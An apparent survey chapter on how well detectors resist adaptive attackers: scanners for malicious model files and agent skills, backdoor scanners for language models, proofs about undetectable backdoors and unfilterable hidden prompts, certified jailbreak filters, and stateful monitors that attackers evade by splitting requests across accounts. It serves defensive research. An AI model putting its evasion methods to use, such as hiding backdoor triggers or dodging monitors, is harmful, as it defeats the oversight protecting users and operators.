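PickleScan's detection rate falls from 94% on known files to 48% on disguised ones, while ModelShield's rises from 56% to 100%. ModelShield's low score on known files depends partly on which files count as malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (many only printed a message), four were broken and one had the wrong label. Excluding those 28, it caught 47 of the remaining 56 files, and 52 after Ali and Case installed some missing software.

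ModelShield's perfect score on the disguised attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Attackers had designed the disguises against scanners that read files, so this was a static test for ModelShield. Of the 29 attacks, 25 also carried the same payload, chosen because it produces behaviour that a monitor can observe. Ali and Case report no attack designed to beat ModelShield, and they acknowledge that a payload might not act during the scan if it waits for a particular input or runs after a delay.

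ModelShield also scanned 145,000 recent uploads and found 41 malicious ones. The older scanners caught between 29% and 93% of these, but this comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only files that ModelShield had flagged. In a fairer check on 10,000 of the uploads, the older scanners together raised 565 flags, of which eight were correct. ModelShield caught five of those eight.

Attacks designed to evade the older scanners succeeded even more often than the 29 disguises suggest. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 functions that attackers could misuse. Almost all of them got past most scanners, and 89% got past the best one. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, found that PickleScan and ModelScan each caught all but one of a set of known malicious files and none of 3,000 files made with new methods.

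Scanners for agent add-ons, usually called skills, have the same problem. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that teaches an AI agent a task, and a malicious one can use the agent's privileges to steal passwords. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 1,613 malicious skills from a public marketplace. Their attacker could read the scanners' rules and check each change against the scanner itself. With the stronger of two disguise methods, each of the eight scanners missed more than 90% of the skills it had originally flagged. On a separate set of 622 malicious skills, a scanner from Cisco caught 98.6% before the disguise and about 10% after it. *SkillSentry* (2026) also found that rewriting the code of harmful skills stopped some scanners from recognising them.

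Ji and colleagues built a detector, SkillDetonate, which runs each skill in isolation. It caught 88% of the 622 original skills and 84% to 91% of the disguised versions. Because SkillDetonate flags only harmful behaviour that it observes, this confirms that most of the disguised skills still did harm. But the disguises were meant to fool scanners that read files, so these results don't show how well SkillDetonate would detect skills from an attacker who had studied it.

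### Models with hidden backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a secret phrase, appears in its input. The file contains no malicious code, so a scanner has to find signs of the backdoor in the model's weights or behaviour. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on this problem for several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that statistical analysis of the weights works best on small models and much less well on large ones. They call large language models an unsolved security challenge.

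Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that prompts a suspect model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches those fragments for likely triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output and flagged none of 13 clean models. With a clean sample this small, a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still produce no false positives about one time in 18.

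Microsoft warns that the scanner is less reliable when a trigger can lead to many different outputs, and that it may miss some other types of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to prompts written in the tone of someone obsessed with Harry Potter, but not to prompts that merely mention the books. Of 512 texts sampled from the backdoored model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Nobody had designed this backdoor to escape the scanner, and Microsoft's announcement describes no test against an attacker who tried to.

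*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests its own scanner against an attacker who adapts. The scanner compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and identifies the token most likely to belong to the trigger. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two kinds of small model. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models to keep the scanner's statistic low. The scanner failed on all eight, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

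The trigger was still the top candidate in some part of each of the eight models, so a scanner that listed ten candidates would have found it. Khilar doesn't offer this as a defence because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause. The experiments also used only one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters.

### When constraints slow an attacker

Having to preserve meaning or function limits an attacker little if the detector measures something else. Machine-written text can keep its meaning while its word statistics change, and a malicious skill can do the same harm with different code. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested this idea on humanizers by counting the facts they altered. Tools that kept more facts intact tended weakly to evade detectors less often, as expected if accuracy limited evasion, but this could easily have been chance. The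 two tools that evaded detectors least still altered facts in about half of the documents. An open model kept 96% to 97% of the facts, and about three-quarters of its rewrites escaped detection at a 5% false positive rate.

A constraint helps more when the detector measures something the attack needs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector that measures how strongly a trigger influences the model's predictions. When the attacker trained the model to reduce that influence, the backdoor stopped working. Khilar's scanner examined weights that the backdoor could work without. Restoring them all to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so they held only a trace of the trigger, which an attacker could hide without weakening the backdoor.

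In other tests, trying to evade detection made the backdoor less effective or less precise. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a detector for models that match images with text. An attacker who knew the method made the backdoor respond only to an exact trigger, which lowered its success rate by 30% to 40% on average, and the detector still found it reliably. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), an adaptive attacker escaped detection, but the backdoor also responded to words that weren't the trigger, with a median success rate of 42% compared with 13% for an ordinary backdoor. An existing filter could also remove the trigger words from the input. In all three of these tests, each detector's developers designed the attack, so an outsider might find a way to evade detection with fewer drawbacks.

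Detectors that run a file also measure behavior the attacker needs, because stealing a password requires reading it and sending it somewhere. But the file can do harm on the victim's computer without doing any during the test. For most of the malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the harmful instructions but didn't carry them out during the test.

### Searching on an offline copy

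An attacker who has a copy of the detector can query it as often as their own computers allow, and the maker can't limit these queries or know about them. Many of the scanners in this section are open source, and ModelShield's code is also public. ModelShield takes an average of 18 seconds to scan a model, so an attacker could test a thousand versions of a file in about five hours on one machine. The same test would take less than an hour with PickleScan.

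Secrecy makes the attacker's search harder. Hugging Face also uses closed-source scanners and shows the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so a file that an attacker has tested only against the open-source ones may still be flagged. But the verdict is public once the file is uploaded, and the attacker can then upload another version. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that these scanners often disagreed about the same files, which is a reason to use several.

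### Whether retraining restores the detection rate

Defenders usually respond to a successful attack by adding it to the training data or the list of forbidden functions. This generally works against the same attack. *MASH* (2026), which presents a method for disguising machine-written text, retrained a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 disguised ones. The detector then caught more of the disguised texts but made more mistakes on undisguised text.

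Updates to model-file scanners have had similarly narrow effects. Pradhan and colleagues found that older attacks now succeed less often because scanner makers have blocked them, while the new methods get through. Khilar repeatedly repaired the rule for choosing which weights to examine, and each time either found another low-effort way to defeat it or expected that one would work. The guard model that Kanwat retrained likewise resisted new variants of a known trick but failed against a fresh search.

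Attacks can keep working for months after they are published. In March 2026 someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that gave an outsider control of any computer that opened it. The file used a disguise published in August 2025 in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, whose researchers had already warned the affected companies. Ali and Case report that none of the platform's scanners flagged the file in its first three days, during which people downloaded it 108 times. They classify it as real malware, although the account's name included the word "Testing".

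## What proofs establish about detection

A proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of, not just those tried in an experiment. Some proofs show that a detector will catch every attack of a certain kind, and others show that no detector can. All of them depend on assumptions about the attacker, the detector or the model behind it, so a correct proof may not apply to a particular detector.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

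Researchers who couldn't build classifiers that label adversarial images correctly often tried to detect such images instead, expecting this to be easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that success at either task implies success at the other, if computing time is ignored and the permitted change to an image is half as large for classification as for detection.

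The proof treats a detector as a classifier that may reject an image instead of labelling it. The detector is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of x. The distance must obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that labels an altered image x̂ as follows:

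1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it doesn't reject, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it. Any image x′ that the search finds satisfies

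distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector therefore has to label x′ correctly or reject it. The search accepts only images that the detector doesn't reject, so the classifier's output is correct. This makes the classifier robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect any four errors can correct any two.

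The search makes this classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 4/255 leaves up to nine options for each, so there are up to 9^3072 candidate images. No known efficient method is guaranteed to find the right kind of image when the detector is a neural network.

Tramèr uses the construction to check whether published claims are plausible. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. A claim about a detector is therefore suspicious if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

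To make the comparison, Tramèr derived a lower limit from each detector's reported figures:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks and mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves an accuracy of at least 56% at distance 4. This implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of achieved 10%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than the best available. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers, including Carlini and Wagner, broke several of these detectors.

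Passing this check doesn't show that a detector is secure, though. The Odds are Odd claimed at least 66% at 8/255, which looked plausible because it was below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at 4/255. But Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the detector's detection rate to zero.

The theorem also doesn't show that detection is impossible. People recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification is presumably achievable. The theorem is hard to extend to chat filters, because no obvious distance ε covers every harmful wording of a request.

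### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters directly. They assume an untrusted language model and a filter that runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's developer may query the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's internals once deployed. The filter must let through prompts from some innocent source that produces many different prompts. They also assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take everyone except their creator a set amount of time to solve.

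Under these assumptions, they prove that for any such source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and an attacker that defeat every such filter. The attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output, but no such filter can distinguish them from innocent prompts.

The puzzle in their proof is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two secret primes

Without the primes, the only known way is to square a number t times in sequence, and adding computers doesn't help. The creator knows the primes and can shrink the exponent first. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 bits, others need a billion squarings while the creator needs a few thousand multiplications. The attack then has three steps:

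1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The innocent source is itself a language model, which picks each word at random according to its probabilities. The attacker runs it with the bits from step 1 in place of random numbers, so the resulting prompt reads like any other from that source.
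3. The target model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter can recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look random.

Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions. In the table, a one-way function is one that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A "polynomial-time" program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This is the usual definition of an efficient program.

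| What the filter checks | Link between attacker and model | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Time-lock puzzles | Those significantly faster than the model |
| Prompts | A shared secret key | One-way functions | All polynomial-time filters |
| Prompts | A public key belonging to the model | Public-key encryption | All polynomial-time filters |
| Outputs | None | Time-lock puzzles | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model |

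Ordinary chatbots don't decode puzzles hidden in their users' word choices. Ball and colleagues concede that their model behaves in a "contrived and deliberately pathological" way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed artificial. Their argument is a good reason not to trust a filter to contain a model from a hostile supplier, but a weaker reason to doubt a filter on an honestly trained chatbot.

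The result about outputs is also limited by its definition of harm. The proof counts an output as harmful when a puzzle hidden in the text decodes to something harmful, so the harm is hard to recognise by construction. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is therefore more relevant to a business plan with concealed consequences than to plainly written instructions for a weapon.

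Several kinds of defence remain possible. A prompt filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the time-lock puzzle, although Ball and colleagues ask why an operator who had such a filter would still need the untrusted model. A filter that reads the model's internals also falls outside the theorems. In the construction, the model has to decrypt the hidden request before answering it, so a probe on its activations might detect the decryption. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines the probabilities that several models assign to outputs, without inspecting the outputs themselves.

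Extra computing power can provably help a defender in some cases. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that for every classification task a program can learn efficiently, there is an attack that beats every defender with much less than the square root of the attacker's resources, a defence that withstands every attacker with much less than the square root of the defender's, or both. If one side had a trillion steps, the other would have fewer than about a million. The theorem doesn't establish which exists for a task such as filtering prompts. For tasks with many valid answers, they construct a case in which a defender succeeds by computing more after seeing the input, while no fixed model with the same training budget can. That proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions.

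A theorem can also be narrower than its paper's title suggests. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that certain "wrappers", programs that rewrite prompts before they reach the model, can't remove every prompt-injection weakness. The proof assumes that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version. It excludes systems that may reject a prompt and filters that check outputs, so it excludes most detectors that companies use.

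### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The backdoor scanners described earlier look for traces that an attacker may be able to remove. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a backdoor has to leave any trace. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application to get the decision it wants.

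If one-way functions exist, the company can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. It behaves normally unless the signature is valid, and only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures. Someone without the key can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an auditor who reads the classifier's code or weights may notice it.

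Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It works for a simple method called random Fourier features, which draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the last. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and use as a basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the key.

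The second construction also makes robustness harder to certify. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that method. The backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example near every input, yet any efficient test that accepts the classifiers trained without the backdoor will accept it too.

A buyer still has options that don't depend on detection. The buyer can demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, but this works only if the random numbers come from a trusted source. The buyer can also add random noise to each input and average the classifier's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if its changes to the input are much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level may use larger changes. Further training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues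 show how to build networks that it doesn't alter. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that for some tasks, depending on the mathematical structure of the correct answers, a user can remove or weaken a backdoor without finding it.

A newer theorem is more favourable to defenders when the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, assumes that information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, so the training procedure has to learn the rule that identifies triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the data. The defender's difficulty is getting examples of the trigger, which access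 to the weights doesn't provide. The theorem doesn't contradict the 2022 constructions, because those attackers tamper with the random numbers or the model itself.

### How erase-and-check guarantees detection

A certificate is a proof that a particular detector will withstand every attack within a stated limit. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, provide one for attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt, such as a string of apparent gibberish at the end. Their procedure, erase-and-check, takes an ordinary filter and a maximum length d:

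1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a request P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. Erase-and-check therefore flags the altered prompt whenever the filter flags P alone:

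detection rate on P + suffix ≥ the filter's detection rate on P, for every suffix of at most d tokens

The tester doesn't need to run any attacks to obtain the certified rate. Erase-and-check has a certified rate of 92% on 520 harmful prompts when it uses the language model Llama 2 as its filter, and 100% on 120 prompts when it uses DistilBERT, a small classifier. Without erase-and-check, a gradient attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

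The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker may add tokens elsewhere. These are the counts for a prompt that is 40 tokens long after the attack:

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | About 4.6 million |

On Kumar and colleagues' prompts, checking for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Their faster versions check only some of the possibilities and have no certificate.

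Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. With Llama 2 and up to 20 erased tokens, the procedure flagged about 3% of safe prompts written by ChatGPT. Anthropic's first system, by comparison, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The certificate also depends on a static test, because it extends the filter's detection rate on a fixed list of requests to the same requests with added tokens. It covers no other change. An attacker who rewords the request creates a new P, which the filter may not recognise. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks such as role-play scenarios, where the attack isn't contained in a removable string. The attack success rate was the same however many tokens they erased. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these prompts don't meet its conditions.

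### Certificates with other limits

Later certificates cover different kinds of changes or require weaker assumptions. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the jailbreak success rate declines gradually as more characters change, so it replaces "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". The resulting guarantee is weaker but rests on a more realistic assumption.

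*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model against attackers who change a limited number of tokens. It also reports that its method cut the success rate of gradient attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The certificate doesn't guarantee the 1.2%, which was measured against particular attacks. For malware, the guarantee in *RS-Del* (2023) covers attackers who insert, delete or replace a limited number of bytes. It doesn't cover an attacker who can add more bytes than that without breaking the program.

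Some researchers try to certify a region of meaning instead of a number of edits. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, recorded the activations that 10,000 toxic texts produced in each of three classifiers and drew boxes around them. Each classifier's last step is a weighted sum, so they could calculate the lowest score anywhere in a box. Every classifier had at least one "safety hole", a point in the boxes that scored below the threshold.

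These holes are hard to interpret. A point in a box may not correspond to any text anyone could write, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert the points back into prompts. The single box for GPT-2 also enclosed a large share of the harmless texts they tested, so some holes may lie where the classifier is right to pass the input. They also used a smoother statistical description of the toxic activations, and estimated that the classifiers flagged between 55% and 90% of the region it covers at their usual thresholds.

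In other work, "certified" refers to a statistical limit on errors. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that a filter misses no more than a set share of attacks drawn from the same source as the test data. For example, a filter that misses none of 300 randomly drawn attacks has a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This is a more careful way to report a static test, but the paper states that the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

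### What a report can claim from a proof

It would be accurate to say that erase-and-check with Llama 2 flags about 92% of the 520 listed requests, as worded, with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. It would be false to call the system "certified against jailbreaks." The 92% figure should come with the false positive rate and running time at the same setting, because both change with d, the maximum suffix length.

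A certificate for one decision also doesn't show that the decision is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most certificates only guarantee that the verdict stays the same for all inputs within some distance of the original. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified on every input but useless. If an attacker has already tricked the detector into labelling a harmful file "safe", the detector may certify that label too. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend disclosing certificates only to trusted users. A developer can follow this advice and still publish the overall certified rate.

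Impossibility theorems are just as narrow. Ball and colleagues prove that filtering fails for some model, which need not be the model behind a given product. Cryptographic hardness describes how work grows with the size of keys or puzzles, so it doesn't give the number of queries or the price of attacking a particular filter. The search attacker that Nasr and colleagues ran against four prompt-injection filters typically needed a few dozen queries when it succeeded, and it used no cryptography. No one could have predicted that figure from the theorems, which also don't rule out a filter that takes a million queries to beat.

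## Query budgets and detectors that watch for the search

A claim that a filter resists attack means little unless it states the query budget, the number of queries the attacker could make, as in "at most 5% of goals achieved within 1,000 queries". When Nasr and colleagues' search attacker got past a prompt-injection filter, its first success typically took 21 to 46 queries. A test that stopped at ten would have missed most of those successes and made the same filters look much stronger.

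Two attackers with the same query budget can be in very different positions, because one may learn more from each answer than the other, or may lose an account whenever the detector flags a query.

### What an attacker learns from one answer

A blocked-or-allowed verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the detector blocks a share p of the attacker's queries, the average information in each verdict is

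H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A block-or-allow response gives the attacker an average of one bit of information per query when the detector blocks half the queries, but only 0.08 bits when it blocks 99% of them. When nearly every attempt fails, the attacker usually can't distinguish a change that almost worked from one that made things worse, because both are blocked. A score given to two decimal places has about 100 possible values and can carry up to 6.6 bits.

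Hiding the score slows an attacker down, but less than it once did. In 2018 Wieland Brendel and co-authors published the Boundary Attack, which finds adversarial images using only the classifier's final label. It needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A limit of 10,000 queries per attacker would have stopped the 2018 attack but would not stop many of its successors, so a defence that relies on a query limit can weaken as attacks improve.

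### Why a flagged query costs more

Debenedetti and colleagues object to counting all queries alike. Someone who uploads holiday photographs to a social network attracts no attention, while someone whose uploads keep triggering the nudity filter may lose the account. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = all queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. To estimate the ratio, they looked at published rules. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in a single album. From such figures they conclude that a flagged query costs an attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

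Existing attacks did not account for this. The table shows the median number of queries each of four attacks needed to reach the same size of change on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A query counts as flagged if the classifier gives it the label the attacker is trying to avoid.

| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
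| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

The attacks rank in the same order whether you count all queries or only flagged ones, but the order changed when Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned them to get fewer queries flagged. A well-known puzzle shows how this is possible. Suppose you want to find the highest floor of a 10,000-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. Halving the range each time takes about 14 drops and breaks about seven eggs. Going up one floor at a time from the bottom breaks only one egg but may take 10,000 drops. If you can break two eggs, about 200 drops are enough. In an attack, each drop corresponds to a query and each broken egg to a flagged query.

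OPT, the worst attack in the table, then needed only 686 flagged queries, 267 fewer than the original HopSkipJump. But it made roughly 1.7 million unflagged queries, about 350 times as many as before. That trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query is over 6,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. Which attack is better therefore depends on how the service punishes flags, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing both counts.

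Raising fewer flags doesn't always take so many extra queries. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the RayS attack needed 225 queries and raised 172 flags. The redesigned version needed 311 queries and raised 79 flags. If a service closed each account after seven flags, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12.

### How stateful detection works

A rule that counts flags misses an attacker whose queries mostly pass. But a search also leaves a pattern, because it usually consists of many slightly different versions of one input. Stateful detection looks for this pattern across queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, presented the first such detector for adversarial images. It works in four steps:

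1. The service turns each submitted image into a list of 256 numbers, chosen so that images that look alike get similar lists, and stores the list under the user's account.
2. When a new image arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar lists in that account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images, sent in random order, would trigger it.
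4. The service bans the account, and the attacker has to open another.

A ban doesn't erase what the attacker has learned, so the search can continue from a new account. Chen and colleagues therefore measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. Two existing attacks always succeeded eventually, but the Boundary Attack lost an average of 288 accounts and a gradient-estimation attack lost 6,377. Each account lasted about 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries for its comparison, so it caught these attacks almost as early as it could.

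Chen and colleagues then designed attacks that disguise the similarity between queries. The best attack succeeded 76% of the time and lost 97 accounts. It would have lost only 12 to a simpler detector that compared pixels directly, so the number of accounts lost depends heavily on how the detector compares queries. Chen and colleagues point out that no detector of this type can catch an attacker who searches on a separate model and submits only the finished image.

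### Attackers who learn what counts as similar

Banning individual accounts is a weak defence if accounts are easy to get. Blacklight, a later system, keeps one record for all users and rejects any query that is too similar to an earlier one. PIHA works in much the same way but compares images using a different kind of fingerprint. The Blacklight paper reports that none of the attacks it tested succeeded, even when the attacker disguised the queries.

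*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested both systems, the 2019 detector, and a fourth system built for malware. It confirmed that unmodified attacks always failed against Blacklight. But an attacker can learn something from each rejection about which queries the system counts as too similar. When the attacker chose the best of six methods, attacks that used this information succeeded at least 99% of the time against each of the three systems that reject queries, on every dataset tested.

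Evading Blacklight added little to the cost of an attack. One attack took about 1,500 queries against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended classifier. At the prices of commercial services, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest cost increase that Feng and colleagues mention was about $18.

Against the 2019 detector, Feng and colleagues opened more accounts, and never needed more than 21. The Boundary Attack used 14, compared with 288 in the 2019 test. An account lasted about 50 queries in both tests, but the later attack needed only 680 queries in total, compared with 14,720 in the earlier one. Feng and colleagues accepted any wrong label, while the earlier attackers had to produce a particular one, and the two teams also measured the size of the change differently. The number of accounts needed therefore depends on the attacker's goal and method as much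 as on the detector.

Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of systems like Blacklight and argue that the trade-off between detection and false positives is inherent in them.

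### Monitoring language-model traffic

Text is harder to monitor this way because an attacker can reword a request completely and innocent users often ask similar questions. Recent monitors therefore group queries by meaning and use a language model to judge whether a group looks like an attack.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a stateful monitor for cyberattacks split across many accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks and refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The advantage shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and that share may be much larger in a real service.

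Six people with full access to the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. Brown and colleagues used the weaknesses they exposed to improve the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text after switching accounts. In one family of attacks, it caught 528 of 644 sessions. This is a detection rate per session, not an attack success rate, and an attacker may need only one of the 116 sessions that went undetected.

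In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to protect a filter from attackers who search for jailbreaks using only its verdicts. They ran two automated search attacks on 35 harmful requests. Adding the monitor cut the success rate of one from 77% to 0% and of the other from 80% to 9%. The researchers then adapted both attacks to the monitor, and success rose to between 97% and 100%. It stayed at 89% or more when the attacker had to guess how the monitor measured similarity.

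As with images, the monitor stopped the attacks that existed when its developers built it but failed against attacks designed for it. These results don't show that every stateful monitor will fail. Sabolić and colleagues attacked their own versions, which used general-purpose models instead of purpose-trained classifiers and had no information about accounts. They still call the approach promising and note that monitors linking queries in other ways may not have the same weaknesses.

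*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a better result on the narrower problem of stopping attackers from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions. Its detector, AdvGuard, links related queries and held exact leaks to between 0% and 1% against two attack programs that adjust to the chatbot's responses. Both programs already existed, so the test is weaker evidence of how AdvGuard would perform against an attacker who sets out to defeat the linking.

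Linking requests is hardest when each request is acceptable on its own and the accounts sending them have no visible connection. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten monitoring policies on harmful tasks that an attacker had divided into permissible parts. Each policy could refuse at most 1% of innocent requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of other traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. In one comparison, an attacker succeeded 47.2% of the time with a fixed approach and 99.4% of the time when learning from which requests were blocked or allowed.

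Sun and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, an attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows, under any policy that keeps false refusals below a low limit. Their proof assumes that the service has no independent evidence of who is behind the accounts. Reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account would change the result.

### What the monitoring costs other users

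Storage is the smallest burden, at least for images. Chen and colleagues calculated that a user who sent 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would generate 10.8 million stored lists, which would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the service about 14 cents a month. The service has to delete records eventually, so a patient attacker can avoid detection by waiting. If the service keeps records for 100 hours, Chen and colleagues' best attack would take more than a year this way.

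Privacy is a larger concern, because the service has to keep information about everyone's queries to find the few that belong to a search. Storing a short list of numbers in place of each image exposes less. Monitors for language models may need to keep more. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores suspicious conversations and passes several of them, from different accounts, to the language model that makes the final judgement. Checking customers' identities would make it easier to link queries, but it would reduce privacy and exclude people who can't or won't identify themselves.

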